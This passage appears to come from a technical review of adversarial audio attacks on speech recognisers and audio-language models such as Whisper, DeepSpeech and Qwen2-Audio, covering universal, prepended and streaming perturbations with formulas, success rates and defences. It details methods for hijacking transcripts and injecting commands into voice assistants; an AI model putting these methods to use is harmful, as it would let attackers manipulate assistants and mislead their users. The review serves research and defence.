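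The SNR of the selected versions ranged from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, where the perturbation has almost as much energy as the music. Between 32% and 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal, though nobody could make out the hidden phrase. Yakura and Sakuma call the sounds almost unnoticeable, which is more accurate for the hidden phrase than for the noise. They didn't test the unaltered clips, so some of these listeners might have heard something abnormal in those too.

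Both studies found that an attack must be louder to work when played in a room. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, argues that listeners could still notice earlier successful over-the-air attacks. He also reports an exception to the trade-off, in which measures to make the perturbation less audible tended to make it more robust, though they required far more computation. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, masking lowered the success rate, so the effect may depend on the recogniser or the method.

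### What the complete recording gives the attacker

One advantage of editing the file is that the attacker can align the perturbation exactly with the speech, because both are in the same list of samples. The second version of Carlini and Wagner's attack needs this alignment because it shapes the sound to produce a particular letter in a particular DeepSpeech frame, which lasts 20 milliseconds. If the perturbation started 20 milliseconds late, each change would fall in the next frame.

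The attacker can also use what is already in the recording. Carlini and Wagner observed that longer recordings are easier to turn into a given sentence, and suggested that the attack can silence the sounds it doesn't need and keep those that fit. Yakura and Sakuma hid three phrases in each of two clips, a cello piece and a song. For every phrase, a perturbation 2.4 to 8.1 dB quieter was enough in the song. They think that some of the singer's speech sounds helped to form the hidden phrase. Two clips are weak evidence for this, but an attacker who had never heard the song could not have planned to use those sounds.

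Knowing the recording also helps the attacker hide the perturbation. The threshold θₓ in Qin and colleagues' penalty is computed from the recording x. An attacker who doesn't know whether the next tenth of a second will contain a loud vowel or a pause cannot tell which frequencies the audio will mask.

Together, these advantages let an attacker replace a whole sentence with another by adding only quiet sound. An attacker can insert words without hearing any speech. Liu and colleagues, for example, prepend a segment that the recogniser transcribes as a phrase before the victim's own words. To replace the victim's words, an attacker must also suppress them, which is much easier when the attacker knows what they are and when they occur.

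### Success and audibility in 2025 and 2026

DeepSpeech is long out of date, but the method works on newer recognisers. *TransferBreaker* applies untargeted attacks to two large versions of Whisper, to Wav2Vec 2.0 and to Meta's multilingual model MMS, after fine-tuning each for Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The attacks raised the average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. The attacker computed each perturbation on the public model that had been fine-tuned, so the attack did not need full white-box access to the fine-tuned version. Whisper is therefore vulnerable to an attacker who uses its own gradients, although it resisted the perturbations that Xie and colleagues built on CTC models.

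These perturbations are also quieter than those of Xie and colleagues. *TransferBreaker* keeps the SNR at or above 27 dB by capping every sample of the perturbation at √(P(x)/10^2.7), where P(x) is the average squared sample of the speech. This cap is about 4.5% of the speech's root-mean-square amplitude. Xie and colleagues' PGD attack, at 20 dB, never raised the WER above 17%, but it could change only three seconds of each recording. The two studies also used different languages and models, so the gap between their results does not measure the effect of the window alone.

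Other attacks regenerate the speech instead of adding sound to it. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* alters a learned representation of the speech, then converts it back into audio with a neural network called a vocoder. Examples made on the small Whisper model produced a WER of 53% on the large one. The paper reports no noticeable loss of speech quality, but because the whole waveform is new, SNR would be a poor measure of how different it sounds.

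Researchers still use the older targeted attacks as tests. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) ran Carlini and Wagner's method and a masking-based one against four kinds of recogniser, including Whisper, with 4,000 rounds for each of 100 LibriSpeech recordings. They found that an attack is less likely to succeed if the recogniser calculates with a different numerical precision from the one used in the search, for example 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. Changing the precision as a defence hardly affected Whisper's WER on clean recordings, which stayed between 2.03% and 2.05% in every format, but one encoder-decoder model's WER rose from 2.92% to 5.75%.

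The likely explanation is the fragility that Carlini and Wagner had noticed. A search for the quietest perturbation stops where the wanted transcript scores only slightly above the alternatives, so rounding errors can change the output. An attacker who knows about the defence can search in all the formats at once. But when Pizarro and colleagues combined their defence with an existing detector, such an attacker needed clearly audible noise to succeed.

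Results are mixed for audio-language models, which answer questions about sound instead of only transcribing it. In *SoundBreak* (2026), perturbing only the audio reduced a model's accuracy on questions about videos from 95.6% to 3.9%, even though the model also received the images. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Qwen2's comprehension remained good under PGD, though its answers became shorter. That attack took its gradients from Wav2Vec 2.0, a very different model, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that use Qwen2's own gradients.

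The audibility of current attacks is harder to judge because papers allow very different amounts of noise. On a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) caps the perturbation at values from 0.0001 to 0.02, and *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) uses caps of 0.01 and 0.1. The largest of these caps is 60 dB above the smallest. If speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, a perturbation with magnitude 0.1 at every sample would be as strong as the speech. A high error rate under such a cap doesn't show that the attack would go unnoticed. Qin and colleagues' listening tests are still better evidence of that than an SNR limit, although they concern an older recogniser.

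### Why speed does not bring live speech within reach

A full-waveform attack needs the complete utterance, so even an instant one would come too late for live speech in a room. A trained network, or generator, can replace the slow search and produce a perturbation in a single pass, but a full-waveform generator must still wait for the utterance to end. Xie and colleagues' generator and the programs that supply it need 0.6 seconds on average for a three-second perturbation. If a generator of this speed took complete utterances as input and somebody spoke a three-second command, it would receive the last sample at 3.0 seconds and finish at 3.6. Its computation would be 6,000 times faster than an hour's search, but the perturbation would still be 3.6 seconds too late for the first sample, and three seconds too late even if computing took no time.

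Cutting the speech into shorter pieces doesn't help either. Even if an attacker waited for only one word, or ten milliseconds of sound, and computed the ideal perturbation for that piece instantly, the piece would already be over. The attacker could play the perturbation over the next piece, but it was not made for that sound, and the attack would now be a prefix-observing one. Gong and colleagues accept this consequence and train their prefix-observing network to imitate a slow search that used complete recordings.

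Much audio is still open to attack under this argument. Someone uploading a file can alter every sample first, as can anyone with access to a stored recording before the software transcribes it. With a replayed recording or synthetic speech, the attacker has the complete waveform before the recogniser hears any of it. The same is true of Yakura and Sakuma's attack. Although the sound travelled through the air, the loudspeaker played the music and the perturbation together from one prepared file, and nobody was speaking.

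Gong and colleagues doubt that replay is much of a threat. The attacker must first prepare the recording and then open a new session with the recogniser, which may be difficult on a secure system. A sudden spoken command will seem suspicious to a nearby user, however natural the recording sounds, and if the user is away, the attacker doesn't need to hide the perturbation.

This objection holds for a voice assistant in a living room, but it assumes that the audio has no other reason to be there. People expect to hear music in a shopping centre, and Yakura and Sakuma imagine an attacker who takes over a building's loudspeakers to reach every phone inside. A phone that answered aloud would still give the attack away. When software transcribes a video or podcast for moderation, there is no session for anyone to notice. People also choose to listen to the same file, so the attacker has good reason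 to keep the perturbation inaudible.

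## Attacks that hear nothing: universal perturbations

An attacker who has heard nothing of an utterance has to play a universal perturbation, and the best one causes the highest average error over all the speech the attacker is likely to meet. To estimate that average, the attacker collects n recordings x₁ to xₙ of other people, with correct transcripts y₁ to yₙ, and looks for

δ* = argmax_δ (1/n) Σᵢ WER(M(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

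within the loudness limit. The search may take days, but the attack itself then consists of playing a file. In practice the search works with the recogniser's loss, as a full-waveform search does. The attacker also needs to test δ* on recordings outside the training set, since a sound that only works on the n recordings is no use against new speech.

Many papers report the success rate, which is the share of utterances on which the attack succeeds, instead of the average error. The two can differ a lot. A sound that produces a WER of 200% on half the utterances and does nothing to the rest has an average error of 100% but a success rate of at most 50%.

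### Computing the sound

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) build the sound by adding up small corrections. They start from silence and go through the training recordings one at a time. If the current sound v changes fewer than half of the characters in a recording's transcript, they search for the quietest extra sound r that reaches that threshold, add r to v, and cut back any sample that exceeds the limit. To find r, they minimise c‖r‖² minus the CTC loss, which balances the energy of r against the damage to the transcript. They repeat the pass until v succeeds on enough of a separate set of recordings.

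They attacked DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner had attacked a year earlier. From 5,000 Common Voice recordings they computed a sound of about nine seconds, and cropped it or padded it with silence to fit each test recording. With a peak 32 dB below that of the speech, or 2.4% of its amplitude, the sound succeeded on 89.1% of unseen recordings. It succeeded on 89.5% of the training recordings, so it had hardly adapted to their particular voices or sentences. Random noise with the same peak did much less damage. The threshold for success applies to the difference between the attacked transcript and DeepSpeech's own transcript of the clean recording, so the recogniser's ordinary mistakes do not count as successes.

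The sounds also transferred, though less well, to a recogniser based on another architecture, WaveNet, where they succeeded on 42% of recordings at the same loudness. Making them 2.5 dB louder raised this to 63% and left the success rate on DeepSpeech at about 88%. Neekhara and colleagues say that 1,000 training recordings were enough for a success rate of 80.47%, but their main results give the same figure for 5,000 recordings, so one of the two statements may be a mistake.

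Adding corrections one at a time has a weakness. Once a recording fails, the search ignores it, and a later correction meant for another recording may repair it again. Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, update the sound on a batch of recordings at once, by minimising

SPL(v) + c · max( highest score of any other class − score of the target class, −κ )

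for every recording in the batch and adding up the gradients. SPL(v) is the loudness of the perturbation in decibels. The second term falls as the target class pulls ahead of the others, until its lead reaches κ. A larger κ gives a safer margin at the cost of a louder sound.

The attacked models only assign a clip to one of a fixed set of classes, which is simpler than transcription. One of them, the winner of a public competition in 2017, sorts one-second spoken commands into 32 classes. On this model, the penalty method produced the attacker's chosen class for 85.0% of unseen clips and any wrong class for 87.5%, compared with 85.5% and 83.4% for adding up corrections. The methods differed more on one classifier of everyday noises, where adding up corrections fooled the model on 91% of the training clips but only 41% of unseen ones. The penalty method fooled it on 90% and 88%. Part of this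 advantage may come from volume, because the penalty method's sound was about 5 dB louder relative to the clips.

An attacker can also train a network to produce the perturbation. In *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2020) first trained a generator for a full-waveform attack, which takes a clip and a target class and returns a perturbation in 0.05 seconds. They then froze the generator, replaced the clip with a vector U, and adjusted U until the output worked on as many training clips as possible. The output is then the same every time for a given target class, so the attacker no longer needs a clip as input.

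Both attacks target the same model, with the same cap on each sample and the same stretch of audio, so comparing them gives a fairly clean measure of how much hearing the clip helps. On a classifier of ten spoken commands, the generator with access to the clip produced the chosen class in 97.8% of attempts, and the universal sound did so in 89.9%. The figures were 98.4% and 89.6% for recognising speakers, and 92.9% and 86.1% for everyday noises. Hearing the clip therefore added seven to nine percentage points. PGD and Carlini and Wagner's method reached 96% and 98% on the commands when they had the complete clip and enough time, so the higher success rate does not depend on the generator. Hearing the clip could help much more in transcription, where a targeted attacker has to get a whole sentence right instead of one class out of ten.

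Xie, Li and colleagues also report that a universal sound computed on a substitute model fooled the command classifier 73.5% of the time, compared with 43.5% for the prefix-observing attack of Gong, Li and colleagues. An ideal prefix-observing attacker could do at least as well by ignoring the prefix and playing the universal sound. The gap therefore reflects differences between the two methods, and perhaps between their loudness limits, more than any benefit from hearing the prefix.

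The main results from these papers are as follows. The victims and goals differ too much for the success rates to rank the methods.

| Source | Victim | Goal | Success on unseen audio | Peak relative to the audio's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neekhara and colleagues | DeepSpeech | Half the characters changed | 89.1% | −32 dB |
| Abdoli and colleagues | Command classifier, 32 classes | Chosen class | 85.0% | −25 dB |
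| Abdoli and colleagues | Command classifier, 32 classes | Any wrong class | 87.5% | −21 dB |
| Xie, Li and colleagues | Command classifier, 10 classes | Chosen class | 89.9% | −30 dB |

### Why one sound works on unseen speech

For a small perturbation δ, the loss on recording i rises by roughly gᵢ · δ, where gᵢ is the gradient for that recording. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a part m, shared by all recordings, and a part uᵢ, specific to recording i and unrelated to the others. Over many recordings the uᵢ cancel out, and the average rise is m · δ. A universal perturbation therefore works to the extent that the gradients share a common part m.

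Suppose m holds a quarter of each gradient's energy, and so half of its amplitude. A full-waveform attacker with a fixed energy limit shapes δ like gᵢ and gets the largest possible rise in loss. A universal attacker shapes δ like m and gets half that rise, or needs twice the amplitude (6 dB more) to match it. A perturbation computed for one recording and played over another gets only a quarter of the largest rise, because three quarters of its energy goes into weak points that the other recording doesn't have.

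Experiments broadly fit this picture. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) computed a separate perturbation for each of five utterances, intended to make the recogniser return an empty transcript. On other people's speech, these perturbations succeeded 0.7% of the time on average. A perturbation trained on the whole LibriSpeech training set succeeded more than 99% of the time against the same recogniser. Classifiers seem to have more weak points that are common to many recordings. Abdoli and colleagues computed perturbations from a single clip that fooled one noise classifier on about 70% of unseen clips, though any of nine wrong classes counted as a success.

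Neekhara and colleagues offer a similar geometric explanation, borrowed from work on images. The boundaries between a correct and an incorrect output lie in related directions around different recordings, so one perturbation can move many recordings across them. Xie, Li and colleagues plotted their perturbations in two dimensions and found that the universal ones fell among those made for individual clips with the same target. This is weaker support than it looks, because the same generator produced both kinds and would tend to make them similar.

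Targeted attacks may also work for a more ordinary reason. Lu and colleagues noticed that their perturbations contained sounds resembling the target phrase. The recogniser may partly be transcribing a distorted voice, which it could do over any speaker if that voice were loud enough.

### The price of a fixed sound

Attacks on DeepSpeech allow a fairly direct comparison between an attacker who knows the recording and one who doesn't. With a perturbation at −31 dB, Carlini and Wagner got exactly the sentence they wanted in every attempt. Neekhara and colleagues, at −32 dB, got a badly wrong transcript in 89% of attempts and could not control its content. Both used Common Voice recordings and measured loudness by peaks. Because the goals differ, the gap can't be expressed as a number, but it is clearly large.

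A universal attacker can also choose the transcript, as long as it is short. Lu and colleagues tried targets of different lengths on the most vulnerable recogniser they tested, with a four-second sound before the speech. "Hello" succeeded 99.8% of the time and "to be or not to be" 67%. When they extended the quotation to ten words, the rate fell to 1.6%, and a sentence of nearly thirty words never succeeded. The less common phrase "carpe diem" needed a much louder sound than "thank you" and still worked slightly less often. A universal attacker can't rely on the victim's own sounds to help produce the target, as a full-waveform attacker sometimes can.

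### Knowing when the speech starts

Neekhara and colleagues add their perturbation from the first sample of every recording. To do the same to a live speaker, an attacker would need to know when the speech starts. Testing the attack without that information would show how much it matters.

In *AudiDoS*, Gong, Ramos and colleagues (2019) at KAIST, Nokia Bell Labs and TU Delft set out to make a sound that an attacker could leave playing next to a voice assistant all day. Their perturbation lasts one second and repeats without a break. During training they rotated it at random, cutting a piece off the end and moving it to the front. When someone starts speaking partway through the loop, the assistant receives a rotated copy, so this training favours sounds that work from any starting point. They searched for a sound that strongly activates every layer of the network, so that the activations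 carry less information about what the speaker said. The search doesn't use transcripts or labels.

They tested the perturbation on a classifier that recognizes 35 spoken words and has a 3.4% error rate on clean speech. For the comparison without alignment, they rotated the perturbation in 0.1-second steps and averaged the results.

| Cap on each sample (full scale = 1) | Peak relative to speech | Random noise | Perturbation aligned | Perturbation not aligned |
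|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −33 dB | 24.2% | 75.3% | 63.2% |
| 0.02 | −27 dB | 30.7% | 87.3% | 78.0% |

So knowing the start time gained the attacker 12 points at the lower volume and nine at the higher. These may be underestimates, because an attacker who knew the start time could have trained a sound for that moment alone, without making it tolerate rotation.

Gong, Ramos and colleagues also attacked DeepSpeech2, a later CTC recogniser, with a loop of only 20 milliseconds. The unaligned loop raised the WER on LibriSpeech from 23.6% to 99.1%, but random noise at the same level raised it to 93.2%. A recogniser that fails this badly under random noise is a poor test of a computed perturbation. The two differ more in character error rate, which was 75.6% for the perturbation and 58.3% for the noise.

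In an office, they played 100 spoken commands from a phone and then from a portable loudspeaker, each 30 centimetres from the microphone, while a second phone beside the microphone looped the attack. At the higher volume, the error rate reached 78% for commands from the phone and 74% for those from the loudspeaker. Without an attack, the rates were 37% and 20%, because playing and re-recording the commands distorted them. Random noise raised both to 48%. The paper's abstract calls the perturbation imperceptible, but its discussion says that people very close to the device could hear a faint noise if they knew what to listen for.

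An attacker can also avoid alignment by using a very short sound. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems* (2022) describes an attack on streaming recognisers with a sound δ that lasts less than a second. For each training recording x, the search improves the average loss of x + δ_r over many delays r, where δ_r is the same sound starting r samples later. The attacker then only has to play the sound at some point while the victim is speaking.

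### Playing the sound before the speech

A prepended segment does not overlap with the speech. To compare it with a sound added to the speech, Lu and colleagues trained three small recognisers on LibriSpeech with the same kind of encoder but different ways of producing text. The first was a CTC model. The second, LAS, is an encoder-decoder model whose decoder uses attention, a set of weights that determines which parts of the audio it uses for each token. The third, RNN-T, processes the audio frame by frame like a CTC model but also uses its earlier output.

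Every perturbation lasted four seconds and was trained to make the transcript of any utterance either empty or "thank you". Samples could use the full 16-bit range, so the sound did not have to be quiet. The table gives success rates on the easier of the two LibriSpeech test sets, with the perturbation's peak relative to the speech in brackets.

| Recogniser | Target | Added to the speech | Played before the speech |
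|---|---|---|---|
| LAS | Empty transcript | 99.4% (−8 dB) | 99.5% (−31 dB) |
| LAS | "thank you" | 98.7% (−1 dB) | 99.9% (−24 dB) |
| RNN-T | Empty transcript | 14.7% (+6 dB) | 41.2% (−4 dB) |
| RNN-T | "thank you" | 1.9% (+6 dB) | 35.7% (0 dB) |
| CTC | Empty transcript | 3.3% (+6 dB) | 1.3% (−5 dB) |
| CTC | "thank you" | 0.0% (+6 dB) | 0.0% (0 dB) |

At +6 dB the perturbation's peak is twice that of the speech, and it still failed against RNN-T and CTC. The main obstacle was utterance length. A four-second perturbation covers only the first four seconds of speech, and the success rate on RNN-T dropped sharply for longer utterances. The prepended segment worked about equally well on utterances of every length, but its success depended on volume. When Lu and colleagues lowered the segment's peak to 18 dB below the speech, its success rate against RNN-T fell from 41% to 3%. They write in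 their introduction that the RNN-T model "would always generate the same wrong predictions" after the segment, but their own results contradict this.

The CTC model was resistant only to targeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to make it output the same two words for every utterance. When Lu and colleagues ran an untargeted universal attack in the style of Neekhara and colleagues, the CTC model had the highest WER, at 106%, compared with 88% for RNN-T and 76% for LAS.

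### How an earlier sound changes later words

In an encoder-decoder model, a sound can disrupt the transcription of words that come after it has stopped, because the decoder ends the transcript by producing an end marker. Lu and colleagues plotted LAS's attention during a successful attack and found it concentrated on the first part of the audio. The decoder produced the target phrase and then the end marker, without transcribing the speech. *Muting Whisper*, discussed earlier, exploits the same marker to make Whisper return nothing.

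Whisper's decoder also begins with markers for the language and the task, and its later output depends on them. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) used a prepended segment to override the task, making Whisper translate speech it was set to transcribe. The attack changed neither the speech itself nor the system's settings.

RNN-T has no such overview of the recording. It keeps an internal state that summarises the text so far, and Lu and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the segment pushes this state into a region from which the model cannot find its place in the speech again. A CTC model doesn't feed its output back into itself, so a wrong label in the segment has no direct effect on later labels. The segment could still affect them indirectly by distorting the encoding of later speech, because the encoder's layers combine information from different times. Lu and colleagues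 found no sound that exploited this reliably.

Adding four seconds of digital silence before each utterance raised the WER of LAS from 4.9% to 11.9% and that of RNN-T from 2.6% to 4.5%, but left the CTC model at 3.6%. LAS was therefore sensitive to unfamiliar beginnings even without an attack, and some of its weakness may come from training on recordings in which speech starts promptly.

### A one-second segment against newer recognisers

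*GhostPrefix*, a 2026 submission to the NDSS security conference that had not yet passed peer review, reports much stronger results with a segment of about one second. The researchers attack 13 openly available models, including six versions of Whisper and three of Wav2Vec 2.0, in three ways. A "prompted" attack inserts a phrase before the victim's words and leaves them in place. A targeted attack replaces the transcript with a chosen sentence, and an untargeted one makes it meaningless.

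The prompted attack succeeded 97.6% of the time on average across the 13 models. The stated average for the targeted attack is 93.4%, although the published results for individual models, which cover only eight encoder-decoder models, average 94.4%. Of those eight, the targeted attack succeeded least often on the largest version of Whisper (83.9%) and most often on one of the small versions (99.6%). The untargeted attack gave an average WER of 118%.

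The five CTC models appear only in the results for the prompted attack, where the segment succeeded between 94% and nearly 100% of the time. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' failure against CTC. To insert a phrase, the attacker only needs the recogniser to label the segment's own frames with that phrase. Replacing the transcript would also mean changing the labels of the later speech.

*GhostPrefix* also reports over-the-air tests in an apartment, an office and a car. The targeted attack succeeded in 89.5% of 330 trials and the prompted one in 91.5% of 780. The loudspeaker was 10 to 20 centimetres from the recording device. In open space, sound loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so moving the loudspeaker from 15 centimetres to 1.2 metres would make the segment about 18 dB quieter at the microphone. A similar reduction made the attack on RNN-T fail almost completely,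 but the two attacks differ in so many ways that only a test at greater distances could show whether this one would still work.

To show that the method works with live speakers, the researchers played the segment immediately before people began talking naturally. The attacker does not need to time the segment exactly, but does need to know that someone is about to speak. In two demonstrations, the inserted phrase also affected other software. A voice assistant answered a simple question incorrectly, and a note-taking program recorded a meeting as cancelled when it had not been.

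During the assistant demonstration, Zoom's transcription of the same conversation contained only the real question. The researchers take this as confirmation that the segment is hard to notice, but it is better evidence that the segment did not transfer to Zoom's recogniser. Finding out whether people notice a sound, or find it suspicious, requires human listeners. Because the segments imitate car horns and notification tones, listeners might well hear them without becoming suspicious.

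### Attacking the encoder of an audio-language model

The attacks on LAS and Whisper exploit the decoder. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, computed their attack without the decoder. They attacked Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes in sound through Whisper's encoder, which is public. Many products combine a public encoder with a language model that outsiders cannot inspect, so an attacker may have gradients only for the encoder.

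They first used synthetic speech to produce the target phrase and passed it through the encoder, which returned a sequence of vectors H₁ to H_L. They then looked for one perturbation that makes the encoding of any speech resemble this sequence, by minimising

average over training speech x of (1/L) Σₜ ( 1 − cos(hₜ(x + δ), Hₜ) )

where hₜ(x + δ) is the encoder's vector for frame t of the attacked speech. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so the loss is zero when every frame matches in direction. Frames after the end of the phrase count too. The perturbation therefore has to produce the phrase and also make the victim's remaining speech look like whatever follows it in the synthetic recording. If it succeeds, the language model receives almost the same input as if somebody had spoken the phrase.

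Ziv and colleagues trained a perturbation for each of three phrases on LibriSpeech and tested it on other audiobook recordings, on telephone speech in three English accents and on one-word commands. On average across the three collections, the model's transcript exactly matched the phrase 92.6% of the time for a door command and 91.5% for a threatening sentence. The wake phrase succeeded 72.8% of the time, even with variant spellings accepted. Random noise under the same cap never produced any of the phrases. Leaving out the language model also made each step of the search 3.7 times faster and halved its memory use.

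The success rate measures only transcripts and does not show what an assistant would do next, although the paper describes the attack as hijacking the model's behaviour. All the tests used files, and none played the sound through the air or put the perturbation out of alignment. The claim that the sound is hard to perceive rests on its low cap of 0.02 and a picture of its spectrum. Within these limits, the result goes well beyond what Lu and colleagues achieved with added sounds. An attacker who has heard none of the speech can make a current type of model transcribe a short sentence of the attacker's choice instead.

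### Recording the sound and subtracting it

Chiquier and colleagues object that a universal perturbation never changes, so a defender who has a copy could subtract it. Subtracting it from an audio file restores the clean speech, except for any damage from compression or clipping. When the perturbation is played in a room, the defender needs a good copy of the sound, its exact timing and volume, and an estimate of how the room has altered it.

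A looped perturbation is easy to copy because it continues when nobody is speaking. A recording of a one-second pause in a quiet room contains a full one-second loop. If the victim never pauses, the defender can cut the recording into pieces as long as the loop and average them. The perturbation is the same in every piece, but the speech differs, so averaging divides the speech's amplitude by roughly the square root of the number of pieces. At an SNR of 20 dB, the speech starts with ten times the amplitude of the perturbation. Their amplitudes are equal after averaging about 100 repetitions, and the speech falls to a tenth of the perturbation's amplitude after 10,000, which takes nearly three hours with a one-second loop.

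Timing is more demanding. At 16,000 samples a second, if the defender subtracts a perfect copy of the perturbation one sample too late, 39% of the amplitude remains at 1,000 Hz. Above about 2,700 Hz, the subtraction makes the perturbation louder. To remove 90% of the amplitude at 1,000 Hz, the defender has to align the copy to within about a quarter of a sample.

The results of Gong, Ramos and colleagues suggest roughly how much of the perturbation a defender has to remove. In their first series of aligned tests, the error rate was 89% with the perturbation at −27 dB, 51% at −39 dB and 18% at −53 dB. Removing three quarters of the amplitude, or 12 dB, might therefore still leave an error rate of around 50%. However, they trained a separate perturbation for each level, and a loud one that has been weakened might do less harm than one trained to be quiet, so the error rate could be lower than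 this estimate.

The room's effect on the sound also changes whenever somebody moves the device. Echo cancellation in speakerphones can follow such changes, but it works from a clean copy of the sound that the phone is playing. A defender with the attacker's original file would also have a clean copy, but one with only a recording from the room would have a version that may fit only that placement of the devices. The attacker can make the defence harder by computing several universal sounds in advance and switching between them, since the defender then has to recognise which one is playing.

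A prepended segment does not overlap with the speech, so subtraction is the wrong way to remove it. The defender could instead discard everything before the first word. This requires software that can tell the segment from speech, but a speech detector may also classify the segment as speech if the recogniser transcribes it as words.

The original papers on added universal sounds do not test subtraction. Abdoli and colleagues leave defences to later work, and Gong, Ramos and colleagues suggest looking for a constant quiet signal in the background but do not try it. The objection is sound for files, where the defender needs only a copy of δ. In a room, it depends on how accurately the defender can estimate the timing and the echoes. The objection applies equally to people who use a universal perturbation to keep their calls private, because an eavesdropper can record and subtract the perturbation.

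## Attacks that hear only the beginning

Chiquier and colleagues trained a network that computes new sound while the victim is still talking, partly because a defender can subtract a universal perturbation. The network predicts the perturbation rather than the speech, since a perturbation fitted to one guess at the next words would usually be played over different words.

For an observed prefix p, the best perturbation is

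δ*(p) = argmax_δ E[ ℓ(x + δ, y) | prefix = p ]

where E averages the recogniser's loss over everything the speaker might say next, weighted by how likely it is. The prefix narrows the average, which for a universal perturbation covers all speech, to utterances that begin like this one.

The gain from hearing the prefix depends on how much it helps the attacker predict the recogniser's weak points. Universal perturbations exploit m, the part of the gradient that all recordings share. The rest consists of a part c that can be predicted from the prefix and a part u that cannot. The attacker may be able to predict c because the speaker's voice stays the same, or because a vowel in progress will last a little longer, so the prefix can help even an attacker who cannot predict the next word. If the three parts are unrelated, the best sound for a prefix-observing attacker has the shape of m + c.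 Suppose m and c each hold a quarter of the gradient's energy and u holds the other half. Under the same energy limit, a universal attacker then gets 50% of the rise in loss that a full-waveform attacker gets, and a prefix-observing attacker gets 71% (√½).

### Five bursts of noise over a spoken command

Gong and colleagues describe the attacker as an agent with partial observation, a standard model in reinforcement learning, where a program acts repeatedly and learns from rewards. The agent's actions are the successive pieces of the perturbation. Its reward, given only at the end of the utterance, is one if the recogniser's answer has changed and zero otherwise, minus a penalty for how perceptible the perturbation was.

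A single reward for thousands of actions makes learning by trial and error slow and unstable. Checking the recogniser's confidence halfway through doesn't solve this, because its output is unreliable when it has received only half a word. Gong and colleagues therefore use imitation learning. An "expert" that has the complete clip finds a good perturbation for each training clip. The network then learns to reproduce that perturbation from the beginning of the clip alone.

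Gong and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognises ten one-second commands, such as "yes", "left" and "stop", with 88.7% accuracy. The perturbation consists of five bursts of noise, each 0.01 seconds long, which together cover 5% of the clip. The bursts all have the same volume, so the attacker only has to decide when to play them. They chose short, loud bursts because they thought that a long, quiet sound would pose no threat over the air.

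Their expert is differential evolution, a search that keeps a population of candidate solutions and combines them into new ones. Each candidate is a list of five start times, and the goal is to find the list that most reduces the classifier's confidence in its original answer. With ten candidates and 75 rounds, this takes about 750 queries per clip. Gong and colleagues needed solutions for more than 20,000 clips, which made a longer search impractical, even though the result still varied with the random starting point.

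During an attack, the network updates its five predicted burst times every 0.01 seconds and plays each burst as soon as its predicted time has arrived or passed. Before the network has received any audio, its predictions are much the same for every clip. In one example, the prediction settled only when half of the speech was over, and the network had already played three of its five bursts by then.

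At the highest volume, the attack changed the classifier's answer for 43.5% of the clips, compared with 90.5% for the best expert. At most volumes it reached between 30% and 50% of the expert's success rate, and it clearly beat random noise. It did almost as well (42.2%) on clips that neither the classifier nor the attacking network had seen in training. The bursts are audible even at low volume. Gong and colleagues argue that the bursts would not arouse suspicion because they sound like a loudspeaker buzzing, but report no listening test.

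An expert that planned its bursts for a low volume did better when the noise was quiet, and one that planned for a high volume did better when it was loud. The networks that imitated these experts differed much less from each other, which helps an attacker, who can't be sure how loud the noise will be when it reaches the microphone.

### Why the imitation fell short

On average, the network played its bursts 0.1135 seconds away from the expert's times. Gong and colleagues also checked the times it predicted after hearing the whole clip, when it was too late to act on them, and these were still off by 0.1091 seconds. Acting on partial information therefore added only about 4% to the timing error, and Gong and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from imperfect imitation of the expert.

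That is right for timing, but timing is an indirect measure of success. If the expert's five times were scattered evenly over the second, an attacker who always guessed their five average positions, without listening, would miss by about 0.134 seconds. The network did only slightly better with the complete clip. Part of its error was unavoidable, since the expert gave different times when it started from a different random seed. A burst at another time may also work as well as one at the expert's time. Gong and colleagues do not report how often the bursts would have succeeded at the times predicted from the complete clip, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 43.5% and 90.5% comes from poor imitation and how much from missing information.

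The training method has two more weaknesses. First, it minimises the squared distance to the expert's times, so when the prefix leaves two times possible, the network learns to predict their average. If the expert would play a burst at 0.3 seconds in half of the clips that begin in a certain way and at 0.7 seconds in the other half, the network learns to predict 0.5 seconds, which may be a bad time in both cases. Second, the expert's times stay the same whatever the network has already done, so the network never learns to make up for a badly timed burst. Gong and colleagues suggest more advanced imitation methods for this second problem.

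A compromise that works on both kinds of clip may be nothing like the average of the two ideal solutions, so training has to measure the damage to the recogniser directly to find one.

### Neural Voice Camouflage

Chiquier and colleagues train their network in this way, without an expert. The network takes in the last two seconds of speech and produces half a second of sound, which the loudspeaker plays after a half-second delay. It uses the speech from 0 to 2.0 seconds to compute the perturbation for 2.5 to 3.0 seconds, then the speech from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds for 3.0 to 3.5 seconds, and so on. The first 2.5 seconds of an utterance are therefore unperturbed. After that, each sample of the perturbation plays between half a second and one second after the newest speech used to compute it.

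The training maximises

E[ ℓ( M( x_t + g_θ(x_{t−r−τ}) ), y_t ) ]

over the network's parameters θ. Here x_t is the speech up to time t, y_t is its correct transcript and ℓ is the CTC loss. The network g_θ receives only the speech up to t − r − τ, where r is the half second that each piece of perturbation lasts and τ is the delay. The recogniser does not change during training. The gradient passes back through it to the perturbation and from there to θ.

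Similar-sounding prefixes occur many times in the training data with different continuations. The network can't predict which continuation will follow, so it can do well only by producing sounds that raise the loss for many of them. The training speech contains the continuations in roughly the right proportions, so nobody has to list them or estimate their probabilities.

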